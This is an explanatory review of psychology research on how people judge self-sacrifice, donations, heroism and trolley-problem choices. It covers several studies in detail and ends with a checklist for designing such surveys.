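### Dying for a bad cause

In *The Martyrdom Effect in Judgment* (2026), the psychologist Christopher Olivola reports six experiments with 4,861 Americans, who read about a man saving members of his group from an attack. In one version he voluntarily gives his life, and in another he achieves the same goal and survives. Participants rated the man and his actions more favourably when he died, although his death left him and his group worse off. They did so even when he belonged to a group they despised and his actions did harm for a cause they opposed.

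These results are hard to explain if people judge acts only by their consequences. But they don't prove that observers praise the loss itself, because a man who voluntarily dies has shown that he was willing to, while a man who survives may not have. A better test would compare him with someone who did the same thing but survived by luck, like a soldier who throws himself on a grenade that turns out to be a dud.

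Bigman, Gray and Choshen-Hillel (2025) argue in *Morally Motivated?* that self-sacrifice matters because it is evidence of a moral motive. For example, we may wonder whether a commander who orders a dangerous attack cares about his soldiers, but we would worry less if he led it himself. In six studies with 3,931 participants, they varied whether people in stories about political policies, risky military decisions and money made a personal sacrifice. Sacrifice made participants' judgments more favorable when the motive was unclear, but made no difference when the motive was clearly immoral.

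The two sets of results are compatible as long as a bad cause leaves some doubt about the actor's motive. They seem to conflict because Olivola found that dying improves people's opinion even of a man who does harm. But someone can serve a terrible cause from a motive that observers respect. The man in Olivola's stories is protecting members of his own group, and a reader who hates the group may still see loyalty or courage in his death. If he were killing for pleasure, his death would not reveal any such motive.

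They would conflict if observers also thought better of a man who died while killing for pleasure. Testing this would require varying the cause and the motive separately in the same experiment. Death may also impress people in a way that smaller sacrifices don't.

### What a large donation reveals

Johnson (2019), in *Moral Reputation and the Psychology of Giving*, tested whether people praise donors for what they give up or for the good they do. In one story, Julia gives $20, $200 or $2,000 to a charity, and her gift cures one child or ten of blindness. Each participant read only one version of a story and rated the gift's praiseworthiness from 0 to 10. Among the 533 Americans in the analysis, giving a hundred times as much raised praise by about 0.8 points. Helping ten times as many people raised it by less than 0.2 points, which could easily have been chance.

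In a second experiment, with 509 people, the stories added that the donor gives away about 30% of a modest salary every year. If large gifts earn praise because they reveal good character, their size should matter less when observers already know that the donor is generous. The effect of gift size on praise fell from about 0.8 to 0.5 points, but a drop that small could be chance. Ratings of the donor's character support this explanation more convincingly. They rose with the size of the gift when participants knew nothing else about the donor, but hardly changed when participants knew about the regular giving. The remaining half-point effect on praise suggests that people may also reward cost a little for its own sake.

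Money may be a special case. When Johnson replaced gifts of money with gifts of time, praise depended on how much good the volunteer did, not how many hours he gave. This may be because donors leave it to a charity to use their money well, while volunteers are responsible for what they achieve. The heavy man is more like a volunteer, because he stops the trolley himself. We therefore shouldn't assume that observers would ignore how many people he saves.

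### Motive, effort and temptation

When psychologists tell observers a helper's motive, it has a fairly large effect on how they judge him. Erlandsson, Wingren and Andersson (2020), in *Type and amount of help as predictors for impression of helpers*, asked 459 Americans about a man who volunteers at a soup kitchen. On a scale from −2 to 5, he scored 3.4 if he gave two hours a week to help his community, but only 2.3 if he gave ten hours because a girl he liked worked there. The difference was about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

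Furr, Prentice and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Doing Good Good Enough?* that sacrifice affected people's moral impressions, but purity of motive affected them most. Their four studies included over 1,200 participants and 150 scenarios.

People may not praise sacrifice only because they infer a good motive from it. In *When it's not easy to do the right thing*, 193 adults and 192 children compared a character who made a psychological or physical sacrifice to act morally with one who made none. Adults and children of eight or nine recognised that the acts involving sacrifice were praiseworthy, but didn't infer that the character must have wanted to be good or overcome an inner conflict. This counts against the simplest version of the motive explanation. However, the psychologists who ran the studies think that people see obligation as able to move a person to act directly. If so, observers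 might admire someone for responding to an obligation without supposing that he particularly wanted to.

Resisting temptation is psychologically difficult, but it also reveals that part of the person wanted to do the wrong thing. *Temptation and Virtue* (2025) describes conflicting results on whether observers think better of someone who was tempted. In 2016, Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom told participants about two children who both keep a promise to tidy up their toys, though only one is tempted to go out and play. Participants more often picked the tempted child as the better one. In 2024, McManus and colleagues found the opposite with adult characters. Furr and colleagues likewise found that people prefer someone who does the right thing automatically to someone who has to make an effort.

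Perhaps we forgive a child for wanting to play but expect an adult to have better desires. In any case, these results are hard to explain if observers simply praise an act more the harder it is on the person who does it. A bystander who turns the trolley onto himself after a terrible struggle may seem braver than one who never hesitates, or he may just seem less devoted to the five.

### Doing more than duty requires

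Psychologists asked 150 Americans to name one act that is a duty and one that goes beyond duty. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the acts beyond duty as more deserving of praise than the duties (5.5 against 3.8), and failure to do them as less deserving of blame (3.3 against 4.8).

The two lists also differed in other ways. When participants named a duty to help someone, that person was usually very close to them, such as a parent, whereas the acts beyond duty mostly helped strangers. Those acts may also have required more sacrifice. The experiment therefore shows that people associate praise with going beyond duty, but not that they praise an act more because it isn't required.

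Research on roles comes closer to comparing the driver with the bystander. *Is extraordinary prosocial behavior more valuable than ordinary prosocial behavior?* distinguishes help that a person's role requires from help that it doesn't. It reports earlier studies in which adults thought better of people who gave less expected kinds of help.

Calling someone a hero may be different from praising him. Kraft-Todd and Rand (2019), in *Rare and Costly Prosocial Behaviors Are Perceived as Heroic*, asked 102 people to name heroic acts, 205 others to judge the resulting list of 80, and another 101 to rate ten of them in more detail. Nearly everyone called some acts heroic, such as jumping on a grenade, but people disagreed about others, such as volunteering at a soup kitchen. The acts that most people called heroic seemed rarer and seemed to require greater sacrifice, and rarity was the better predictor.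 Whether people were supposed to do them made no detectable difference. This fits the suggestion that a driver can be a hero even if he only does his duty.

Kraft-Todd and Rand also found that the more heroic acts didn't seem to do more good, but this result is less reliable. They asked how much benefit the recipient received "in terms of money, time, effort, etc." Participants rated jumping on a grenade to save fellow soldiers 69 out of 100 and volunteering at a soup kitchen 66. They probably didn't think a meal was worth almost as much as a life. The question probably didn't measure what mattered about the rescue, and may also have understated what a person loses by dying. With only ten acts, the study is better evidence that rarity and how much the person gives up matter than that benefit and duty don't.

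### What medal winners say about their rescues

The Carnegie Hero Fund Commission gives medals to civilians in the United States and Canada who voluntarily risk their lives to an extraordinary degree to save someone. The rescue need not succeed, but the rescuer must not be responsible for the victim's safety. A tram driver who steered into a wall to spare the people on the track would presumably be disqualified by his responsibility for their safety, but a bystander who turned the trolley onto himself might qualify.

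In *Risking Your Life without a Second Thought*, Rand and Epstein (2014) studied how 51 of the winners explained their decisions in published interviews. They had 312 people rate statements from 1 (intuitive and fast) to 7 (reasoned and slow). The winners' statements averaged 2.6, close to the 2.8 for ordinary people's accounts of following their intuition and far from the 6.2 for accounts of careful reasoning. Christine Marty, a student who rescued someone from a car in a flash flood, said she was thankful she was able to "act and not think about it".

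Lack of time doesn't seem to explain this. Other participants estimated that in 36 of the 51 cases, the rescuer had at least a minute before it would have been too late.

If observers prefer people who do good automatically, remarks like Marty's should increase their admiration. But a rescuer who didn't think about the danger never decided that a stranger's life was worth risking his own for. His act may show a habit of helping more than a willingness to die. A rescuer can also act on instinct and still be aware of the danger. Kermit Kubitz, who was stabbed while protecting a girl from a man with a knife, said he acted on instinct but also remembered thinking that the man could kill him.

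The interviews are weak evidence of what the rescuers were thinking. Some winners may have been more willing than others to talk to reporters, and people may misremember frightening events. The interviews are better evidence of how heroes describe their acts, and those descriptions are usually what observers base their judgments on.

### When praise misleads

Erlandsson and colleagues also described a doctor who volunteers in the poor areas of Rio. Their American participants thought better of her if she lived in hardship there and saved five lives a year than if she enjoyed a luxurious life outside work and saved 40. The difference was about half a standard deviation, but it was a tenth of a standard deviation in a smaller Swedish sample, so the strength of the preference may vary between countries.

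Because the participants were judging the doctor, their answers are easier to defend. Her willingness to live in hardship suggests that she is devoted to her patients, while the number she saves may depend partly on luck. But this does not mean that saving five people in discomfort is better than saving 40 in comfort, or that the comfortable doctor should move to the slums if this would make her less effective.

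People can admire suffering even when it helps nobody. *Why and when suffering increases the perceived likelihood of fortuitous rewards* cites several studies in which people who punished themselves seemed more moral to observers. In *The Martyrdom Effect*, Olivola and Shafir (2011) found that people were willing to contribute more to a cause when they expected contributing to be painful and effortful. This effect concerns people's own giving, not their opinion of someone who dies, though it has nearly the same name as Olivola's later finding.

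A judge of trolley cases could make the same mistake. Suppose a bystander can stop the trolley by pulling a brake, at no risk to anyone, but throws himself in front of it instead. Observers might admire him more than someone who pulled the brake, although one more person is dead. Or suppose an agent on the footbridge can push the heavy man only by going over the railing with him. We might think better of him than of an agent who pushes and stays safe, because he isn't sparing himself. But the heavy man still hasn't agreed to die, and the agent's willingness to die too doesn't give him any more right to push.

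Praise can also mislead people about what duty requires. The psychologists who asked about duties and acts beyond duty ran another experiment in which 1,146 people imagined visiting an unfamiliar country, and some pictured a stranger there helping an elderly man with his bags. When an onlooker praised the helper, they estimated that 51% of people in that country would help, compared with 62% when nobody commented. They also thought helping was less required when someone praised it. Calling a driver a hero for steering into a wall might similarly suggest that other drivers are free to run people down to save themselves.

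People seem to give more weight to how much good an act does when they compare acts directly. In *Dimensions of Altruism* (2018), Johnson found that they consider it when they judge an ineffective act that involves a large sacrifice side by side with an effective act that involves a small one. A bystander who jumps will therefore look less admirable beside one who pulls the brake and is unharmed.

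## What people choose when they could sacrifice themselves

People can admire a man who jumps from the footbridge without thinking that they should jump themselves. Most trolley experiments don't ask about this, because the agent's own life isn't at stake. In the usual version of Fat Man, the agent is too light to stop the trolley, but some participants offer themselves anyway. *The Role of Self-Sacrifice in Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva, Iliev and colleagues, 2015) quotes one who wrote "I'd jump in front, I weigh 220" in reply to a survey by Bryce Huebner and Marc Hauser, who attributed such replies to the absurdity of the story.

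### Three Options as a survey question

Huebner and Hauser (2011) also put a version of Three Options to the public. In their story, which Di Nucci reprints, an empty boxcar is rolling toward five people. Jesse can switch it to the right, where it will kill one person, or to the left, where Jesse's foot is stuck in the track. One group said what Jesse should do, and another read the same story with "you" in place of Jesse. Di Nucci later gave the "you" version to his own participants, some of whom had already answered a question about Bystander.

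| Survey | Turn it onto the stranger | Turn it onto oneself | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huebner and Hauser, "Jesse" | 43% | 38% | 19% |
| Huebner and Hauser, "you" | 48% | 34% | 18% |
| Di Nucci, Three Options asked first (74 answers) | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| Di Nucci, Bystander asked first (42 answers) | 36% | 31% | 33% |

Huebner and Hauser concluded that Thomson's view is far from common sense, because fewer than one person in five would let the boxcar run on. But Thomson claimed only that the bystander must not turn the trolley onto the workman, not that he should do nothing. In both groups, slightly more than half chose either to let the boxcar run on or to sacrifice themselves.

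A single choice among three acts can't show which acts people think are permitted. Someone who says Jesse should turn the boxcar onto himself could agree with Thomson, Kamm or act consequentialists, who all permit it. That person may think Jesse has a duty to die, or may only be recommending the most admirable act. The 43% who chose the stranger seem to disagree with Thomson, but we don't know how many of the others do.

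The two sets of results also differ from each other. Half of the people who saw Di Nucci's three-way question first would do nothing, compared with 18% of Huebner and Hauser's participants, although the wording was the same. Nothing earlier in his survey could explain the difference, because these people saw this question first. His participants may have been more reluctant to intervene, which is a good reason not to treat either set of percentages as the opinion of people in general.

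### Whether Three Options changes minds about Bystander

Thomson meant Three Options to change readers' minds about Bystander. Di Nucci therefore thought that Huebner and Hauser had missed the more important question of what people think about Bystander after considering Three Options.

In December 2011 he put both questions to 152 people online. One group answered Three Options and then Bystander, and a second answered them in the opposite order. A third group answered Bystander after a three-way question with a stranger on each spur, so they too had first faced a more complicated choice, but one without self-sacrifice.

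| Question asked first | People in the group | Would turn the trolley in Bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Three Options | 75 | 29 (39%) |
| Bystander | 45 | 30 (67%) |
| Three-way choice between strangers | 32 | 18 (56%) |

The difference between 39% and 67% is unlikely to be chance (χ² = 8.8, *p* ≈ 0.003). But it doesn't show that the option of self-sacrifice was the cause, because adding any third option might have made people more hesitant. To test that, we have to compare the first group with the third.

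Of the 107 people in those two groups, 47 would turn the trolley. If the earlier question made no difference, we would expect about 33 of the 47 to be in the first group and 14 in the third, but the actual numbers were 29 and 18. Chi-squared is about 2.8 and *p* is about 0.09, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about nine times in a hundred. The gap is 18 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 38. The data are therefore compatible with considering self-sacrifice having no effect or a very large one.

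Di Nucci acknowledges in a footnote that this comparison isn't statistically significant and that this weakens his claim. But in the main text he calls the drop a direct result of considering self-sacrifice. His experiment supports the more modest conclusion that people who have just answered Three Options are less willing to turn the trolley in Bystander, but it doesn't show whether this is because Three Options lets the bystander die in the workman's place. If the true gap is 18 points, a new experiment would need about 125 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

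His group sizes are also odd. If each participant had been equally likely to get each version, groups as uneven as 75, 45 and 32 would occur less than once in 10,000 surveys. Di Nucci may have assigned the versions with unequal probabilities, or more people may have dropped out of some versions than others. Uneven dropout would be more worrying, because the people who finished might then differ between groups.

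Di Nucci offers two explanations of the effect. Imagining themselves on the spur may lead people to identify with the workman, or it may help them see that they would be asking him to die for strangers. Only the second explanation supports Thomson, and a larger experiment that confirmed the effect would not show which is right, because the percentages would be the same either way. People who identify with the workman may simply have stopped thinking about the five, and they could also be asked to imagine being one of the five.

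### Jumping, pushing and sacrificing a relative

Sachdeva and colleagues directly compared jumping with pushing. In their first experiment, 122 students, most of them Indian men, each read four stories and rated their approval of the agent's act from 1 to 6. In each story, either the agent or somebody else died, and the death was either a side effect, as in Bystander, or the means of saving the others, as in Fat Man.

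| How the person dies | Agent sacrifices himself | Agent sacrifices someone else |
|---|---|---|
| As a side effect (switch) | 3.87 | 3.98 |
| As a means (footbridge) | 3.78 | 3.31 |

Participants approved of jumping more than pushing, by about a third of a standard deviation. They approved of jumping about as much as turning the trolley onto oneself, so it made little difference whether the agent's own body was the means of stopping the trolley. This fits better with people objecting to the use of somebody who hasn't agreed than with their objecting to pushing simply because it uses a death as a means. However, all four averages are close to the middle of the scale, so many participants must have disapproved of the man who jumps or been lukewarm about him.

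The second experiment tested whether people approve of self-sacrifice because the agent loses so much. If so, they should also approve of an agent who sacrifices someone he loves. 364 Iranians and 58 Americans judged seven stories on a scale from −3 to 3. On average, they rated self-sacrifice 0.82, sacrificing a stranger −0.14, and sacrificing a close relative −0.67.

Sachdeva and colleagues conclude that people don't value loss to the agent as such. That seems partly right, but a father who sacrifices his son also kills him without his consent and betrays a special duty to protect him. People might give the father some credit for his loss and still condemn him overall. A cleaner test would vary how much the agent loses by his own death, for example by making him thirty in one story and ninety in another.

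In the third experiment, 184 people from India and the United States saw drawings of the footbridge either through the agent's eyes or from the outside, with matching text. They approved of jumping much more than pushing in the first-person version (4.44 against 3.47 on the six-point scale), but showed no such preference in the third-person version.

This result is puzzling, since a stranger who jumps is the standard example of a hero. A reviewer suggested to Sachdeva and colleagues that seeing the push from a distance may make it less upsetting. The result may also be unreliable. In a much larger sample, Bahník and colleagues found no significant effect of changing "you" to "John", though their story involved no pushing. They also cite two other teams that failed to replicate a related difference between judging oneself and judging others.

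None of these experiments included a heavy man who asks someone to push him, so they can't show whether people care about who acts or about who consents.

### What "wrong", "right" and "should" bring out

Bahník and colleagues report that participants in their first two experiments less often called it wrong to sacrifice oneself than to sacrifice another. The participants, 198 German speakers and 273 Americans, read stories in which pressing a button or opening a hatch saves several people and kills one as a side effect. In one story, most of a submarine's crew are running out of air, and opening a hatch to let oxygen through will crush either the participant or a crewmate.

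When participants were asked "is it wrong?", the odds of approving of sacrificing someone else were about a third of the odds of approving of self-sacrifice in the German experiment, and about half in the American one. When they were asked "should you?", the odds were nearly equal. In both experiments, the difference between the two questions was clear in only two of the four stories.

Asking whether someone should do something and asking whether it is wrong can produce different answers without any inconsistency. Suppose someone thinks that he may open the hatch on himself but needn't, and that he must not open it on a crewmate. He can answer "no" both times when asked whether he should do each, but when asked whether each is wrong, he would say "yes" only about the crewmate.

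Bahník and colleagues noticed a flaw in these experiments. People who tend to agree with whatever they read would distort the comparison, because "yes" to "is it wrong?" condemns the sacrifice, while "yes" to "should you?" endorses it. In a third experiment, 1,578 applicants to Czech universities each rated one of four statements about the submarine: that the agent should open the hatch, that he should not, that opening it is right, or that it is wrong. The table shows all answers on a scale from 1 to 6, with higher numbers meaning more approval of the sacrifice.

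| Statement rated | Agent sacrifices himself | Agent sacrifices a crewmate |
|---|---|---|
| "Should" or "it is right" | 4.04 | 4.27 |
| "Should not" | 3.48 | 3.81 |
| "It is wrong" | 3.80 | 3.67 |

Participants approved more of self-sacrifice only in the last row, and that difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.45). In the other rows, they approved more of sacrificing the crewmate. The finding from the first two experiments therefore wasn't clearly repeated.

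A belief in prerogatives explains this preference better than a self-serving bias, which is what Bahník and colleagues call it. The preference didn't detectably depend on whether the agent was the participant or John, and a participant has nothing to gain by sparing John. If an agent may refuse to die for others, he has less of a duty to open the hatch when it will crush him than when it will crush somebody else. "Should" and "right" seem to make people think about what the agent has to do, and his own loss counts towards excusing him.

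Sachdeva and colleagues asked about approval in their first experiment and appropriateness in their second, and it isn't obvious which of the four statements these questions resemble. These questions may partly explain why they found no gap between self and stranger in the switch cases, while Bahník and colleagues, who asked about wrongness, found one in similar cases.

### When the person judging is in danger

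In another group of studies, the participant is one of the people who may be killed or saved. The best known is by Adam Moore and colleagues (2008), who used 24 dilemmas and found that people were more willing to approve of killing one person when it would save their own life as well as others'. As Sachdeva and colleagues point out, the agent in these stories belongs to the group in danger, so people may have been protecting the group as well as themselves. The agent also can't die in the victim's place. If he refuses to kill, he dies with everyone he could have saved.

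Nonami, Ohtomo and colleagues (2026), in *Third- and concerned-party positions in moral dilemmas*, obtained a similar result in Japan. About 51% of participants thought it right to turn a trolley from five strangers onto one, but 63% thought it right to send toxic fumes from a burning department store toward one person when the participants themselves would be among the five saved. For killing face to face, 21% thought it right in the footbridge case and 33% in a story about hikers who trespass in a clan's cemetery, where the participant must stab one hiker or die with four others. These stories differ in much more than whose life is at stake. For example, the threat in the cemetery story comes from murderous captors rather than a trolley.

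The cemetery story also shows how unstable such percentages are. In a second experiment, Nonami and colleagues gave it to new participants alongside different stories, and 47% approved of the stabbing, up from 33% in the first. That increase is larger than the difference they attribute to the participant's own danger.

In *Effects of perspective switching and utilitarian thinking on moral judgments*, Park, Shin and colleagues (2023) asked 339 Korean students to judge the same three dilemmas first as observers, then as one of the few who would be sacrificed and as one of the many who would be saved. The students approved of the sacrifice more when it would save them, but no less when they would be sacrificed than when they were observers.

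This suggests that people who accept a sacrifice as observers also accept it when they are the workman. But in one of the stories, where villagers are hiding from soldiers, students on the losing side were in the position of the parent who smothers a crying baby. The parent loses his child rather than his own life, and Sachdeva and colleagues found that people judge those two sacrifices very differently. Everyone also answered as an observer first, and may have wanted to give the same answer again.

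Studies of self-driving cars come closer to offering a real choice between one's own life and other people's. Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, told participants that a car could either hit pedestrians or crash into an obstacle and kill its one passenger. In two experiments with a total of 690 people, those who imagined being the passenger were the least willing to have the car crash. Most of them still preferred the crash if it would save two or more pedestrians, and this majority grew as the number of pedestrians rose to ten.

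If we read this as a view about duty, it conflicts with the prerogative, under which nobody has to die to save two strangers. But a passenger who says how the car should act isn't turning the wheel himself, and may be thinking about what rule all cars should follow. His position is also more like the driver's than the bystander's, since he is inside the vehicle that will otherwise kill people. A German ethics commission similarly ruled that people who create traffic risks may not be saved by sacrificing people who don't.

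Participants might also exaggerate their generosity. Mayer and colleagues ran a further experiment with indirect questions and found no sign that people had been trying to look good. One such technique, the Crosswise Model, pairs the sensitive statement with a harmless one, such as "I was born in November or December." The participant says either that both or neither are true of him, or that exactly one is, so nobody can tell from his answer whether he would sacrifice himself. Let *s* be the unknown share of people who would sacrifice themselves, and *b* the known share born in those months. The share who answer "both or neither" is then *sb* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*). If *b* is one sixth and 30% give that answer, *s* must be 80%.

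### Real stakes

Some experiments replace the trolley with choices that have real consequences. For *Ends versus Means* (2022), Bénabou, Falk and Henkel worked with a charity that treats tuberculosis in India. A donation that would save one life on average was already assigned to patients in one state. Participants could redirect it to another state, where the experimenters would triple it, saving three lives on average. Each decision had a 10% chance of being carried out, and the 23 that were carried out paid for treatment expected to save 53 lives. About 25% of participants refused to redirect the money, whether the choice was real or hypothetical.

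This suggests that hypothetical answers partly reflect what people would actually do, at least when others bear the loss. However, redirecting a donation is more like withdrawing aid than like killing, so we can't assume that the same people would throw a real switch. The choice also barely predicted how participants behaved in eleven other tasks. In particular, people who gave up more of their own money for others were neither more nor less likely to redirect the donation. Someone's answer to Bystander therefore seems to be a poor guide to what they would give up for others.

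*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson 2026) replaced the people on the tracks with other participants' one-dollar bonuses. The 301 participants had answered ordinary trolley questions four or five years earlier, and those answers helped predict which bonuses they would destroy. But the decision-maker's own dollar was never at risk. A future study could easily put that dollar on a second spur, which would turn the game into Three Options with a small but real cost.

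*Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making* describes an experiment with real stakes, in which participants traded money against painful electric shocks to themselves or to an anonymous person. They gave up more money to spare the other person pain than to spare themselves, yet they were reluctant to accept pain so that somebody else could gain. The first result fits a constraint against harming others, and the second fits a prerogative not to suffer for others' benefit. Shocks are much less serious than death, so the results may not extend to people sacrificing their lives.

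Simpson (2024), in *Cognitive Reflection Drives Utilitarian Judgment in Self-Sacrificial and Other-Sacrificial Dilemmas*, tested whether hypothetical self-sacrifice is associated with actual generosity. He scored people separately on their tendency to choose the best overall outcome when they would be the victim and when somebody else would. People who contributed more to a shared pot of money in a game scored higher on both measures, as did people who did better on puzzles designed to prompt a quick wrong answer. Telling participants to rely on reason also raised both scores. People who choose to sacrifice themselves in these dilemmas therefore don't seem to be answering carelessly or on an impulse they would reject after reflection. But contributing money in a game is weak evidence that someone would give their life in a real emergency.

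### A checklist for such a survey

These points are for anyone who designs a survey about self-sacrifice or has to decide how much to believe one.

1. Ask about each act separately. For doing nothing, killing the stranger and killing oneself, participants should say whether the act is permitted and whether it is required. A further question can ask which act is most admirable.
2. Use both positive and negative wording, and keep "what should you do?" apart from "what would you do?". A man may say truthfully that he would save himself and that he shouldn't.
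3. Vary consent separately from who acts. The set should include a heavy man who jumps, one who asks to be pushed, and one whom the agent pushes without asking.
4. Keep the rest of the story fixed when the agent's own life is added to it. If the agent is sometimes in a trolley case and sometimes in a burning building, the comparison is spoiled.
5. State what every option will do to everyone, including doing nothing. According to the Psychonomic Society's *When more information leads to greater willingness to sacrifice*, spelling out all the consequences made the odds of sacrificing one person for five nearly 20 times larger. If 20% of people would have chosen the sacrifice before, that is a rise to 83%.
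6. Say who the five are and how the agent came to be there. Swann (2014) suggests that people who feel at one with a group are moved to die for its members, while the first impulse of others is to save themselves. Workmates, countrymen and strangers therefore shouldn't be treated as interchangeable, and neither should a driver and a bystander.
7. Choose a believable way to die. Sachdeva and colleagues remark that a soldier who covers a grenade looks like a hero, whereas a healthy soldier who donates all his organs to save his comrades would look like an aberration.
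8. Check that participants understood the story, and report how many did not. Nonami and colleagues had to drop 348 of the 1,300 people in their second experiment because they misunderstood who could be saved.
9. If the claim is that one question changes the answer to another, include a control question of similar length and difficulty, and test the difference from that control directly. Decide the size of the groups beforehand and report how many people dropped out of each.
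10. Report how many people gave each answer as well as the average. An average of 3.5 on a six-point scale could mean that everyone is unsure, or that half the participants think jumping is noble and the other half think it is mad.
11. Where possible, let participants lose something real. A bonus they can give up to protect five other people's bonuses is a small stake, but it shows whether those who would make a stranger pay are also willing to pay themselves.

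## How far intuitions about trolley cases can be trusted

Philosophers use verdicts on trolley cases as evidence for and against moral principles. But if people condemn pushing the heavy man only because shoving someone is horrible to imagine, their verdict is poor evidence that pushing him is wrong. Psychologists have studied what influences these verdicts by changing one detail of a case at a time, and anyone judging a case can use their results to check a verdict before relying on it.

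### How widely people share the verdicts

In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007), Hauser, Cushman and colleagues put several cases to about 5,000 visitors to a website. Most said that the agent in the switch case, a passenger on a runaway train, may turn it onto one person to save five, but few said that a man on a footbridge may shove someone in front of a train to save five. The gap appeared in all 36 groups they tested, which were sorted by age, sex, religion, education or nationality.

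Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, asked 70,000 people what a man in a series of pictures should do. In every country, people were most likely to endorse turning the trolley and least likely to endorse pushing the man, with Loop in between. Professional philosophers also object less to turning than to pushing. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which asked what one ought to do, 13% said not to turn the trolley and 56% said not to push the man. Many others gave answers such as "it depends".

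| People asked | Turn the trolley | Turn it in a case like Loop | Push the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website visitors, Hauser and colleagues | 89% | 56% | 11% |
| Website visitors in 42 countries, Awad and colleagues | 81% | 72% | 51% |
| Philosophers, PhilPapers survey | 63% | Not asked | 22% |

People everywhere seem to prefer turning to pushing, but they disagree widely about whether pushing is acceptable. The wording of the questions can't easily explain the jump from 11% to 51%. Anyone who thinks the man should push must also think he may, so asking whether he should ought to have produced the lower figure. The samples probably differed. Awad and colleagues estimate that a third of their participants were young, college-educated men, and they cite research showing that acceptance of such sacrifices has risen for decades, reaching 45 to 60% among people born after 1990. In 1985 Thomson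 said that everyone she asked condemned the push, but someone judging the case today can't assume that everyone will.

*Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) compared 94 English and 94 Chinese people, who estimated how likely they would be to act and how many people in a hundred would find it acceptable. Both groups gave higher answers for turning the trolley than for pushing someone. The Chinese participants' answers about turning it were about 0.3 standard deviations lower than the English participants', but their answers about pushing were not detectably lower. An earlier study cited in the paper found a much larger gap, with 81% of Americans but only 52% of Chinese people choosing to turn the trolley. In another, the most common reason Chinese participants gave for leaving the switch alone was that they had no right to intervene. Thomson came to hold a similar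 view, so we can't dismiss these answers as a misunderstanding of the case.

Some of this variation may have more to do with reputation than with morality. Awad and colleagues found that people accept sacrifices less in countries where friends are harder to replace, with a correlation of 0.67 for the switch case across 23 countries. People tend to distrust anyone who would kill one person to save five, and looking untrustworthy does more harm where friends are hard to replace. This explanation is speculative, but it suggests that people judging these cases should ask whether they would give the same verdict if nobody would hear it.

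### What makes pushing seem worse

Someone who pushes the heavy man touches him, uses muscular force on him, and needs his body to stop the trolley. None of this is true of the bystander at the switch, so we can't tell by comparing the two cases which difference people are responding to.

In 2006, Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser tested three factors separately and found that people judge harm more harshly if the agent causes it by acting rather than by failing to act, if he uses it as a means rather than bringing it about as a side effect, and if he touches the victim. When participants explained their answers, they generally mentioned action and contact, but not the difference between means and side effects.

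Physical contact usually goes together with force. In 2009, Joshua Greene and colleagues tested their effects separately by including one case in which an agent pushes the man with a pole, which takes force but no contact, and another in which an agent drops him through a trapdoor by throwing a switch, which involves neither. People condemned the act more when it involved force, but contact made no further difference. The researchers also found that force matters most when the victim's death is needed to save the others.

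Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, repeated these experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries. Force lowered the acceptability of killing the man by 0.6 points on a nine-point scale in Western countries, 0.9 in Eastern ones and 1.1 in Southern ones. Using his death as a means also lowered acceptability in all three groups. The evidence that the two factors strengthen each other was clear only in the West. The researchers had excluded 81% of participants, often because they already knew the trolley problem, but the separate effects of force and means remained when everyone was included. A smaller replication with 268 people, *Effects of personal force and physical contact on moral decision-making*, also found an effect of force.

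McHugh, Francis and colleagues (2024), in *To beckon or not to beckon*, compared two ways of killing without force. An agent far from the track can wave five workers out of the trolley's way, but a man standing nearby will see the wave, step onto the track and die. Or the agent can beckon a large man onto the track to stop the trolley with his body. An earlier researcher had found that people accept the wave and reject the beckoning. McHugh and colleagues added versions in which waving uses the man's body, and others in which beckoning kills him only as a side effect. The choice of gesture made no difference to how people rated the act, but using the man's body lowered the ratings from 5.0 to 3.2 on a seven-point scale.

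In a second experiment, 2,213 people read four stories that varied force and the role of the victim's death. The table shows the share who would say the agent should act, calculated from the statistical model that McHugh and colleagues fitted to the answers.

| How the person dies | Without force | With force |
|---|---|---|
| As a side effect | 79% | 67% |
| As a means | 55% | 47% |

Using the person as a means reduces support by 24 points even without force, whereas force alone reduces it by 12. The stories differ in other ways too, and a follow-up analysis found no clear effect of means in one about a swerving car. Greene found that force matters most when the death is a means, but in this table it matters slightly less in those cases. We therefore don't know how the two factors combine, but people clearly object to pushing for reasons beyond the use of force.

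The victim's distance may also affect people's intuitions. *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) describes an experiment in which the agent always pulls a lever and only the victim's apparent distance changes. Participants were less willing to sacrifice someone who looked close. The experiment had only 46 participants, but if the result is right, it is a reason to distrust these intuitions, because few people think that a man's right not to be killed gets weaker as he moves further away.

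People often don't know why they judge the cases differently. Hauser and colleagues asked participants who accepted turning the train but not shoving the man to justify the difference. They counted an explanation as sufficient if it mentioned any factual difference between the cases, even the agent's sex. Of the 330 people whose answers they could use, only 30% gave a sufficient explanation, with 41% doing so among those who had read some moral philosophy and 27% among the rest. When someone gives a reason for their verdict, then, they may have thought of it afterwards. The verdict could still be right, since people can also recognise a badly formed sentence without being able to state the rule it breaks.

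### Order and wording

The order in which someone reads two cases has no bearing on what the agent in either case may do, so if order changes the reader's verdicts, at least some of those verdicts must be mistaken. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested for order effects in professional philosophers and two comparison groups, using cases about double effect, acts and omissions, and moral luck. Order affected the verdicts of all three groups about equally. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

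This last result is especially a problem for anyone who tests principles against verdicts about cases, because a philosopher who happened to start with a different case might have accepted a different principle.

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about variations of the case and other ways of describing it. This didn't reduce the effects of order or wording, and philosophers were no less susceptible than other academics. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later research has confirmed the findings about philosophers.

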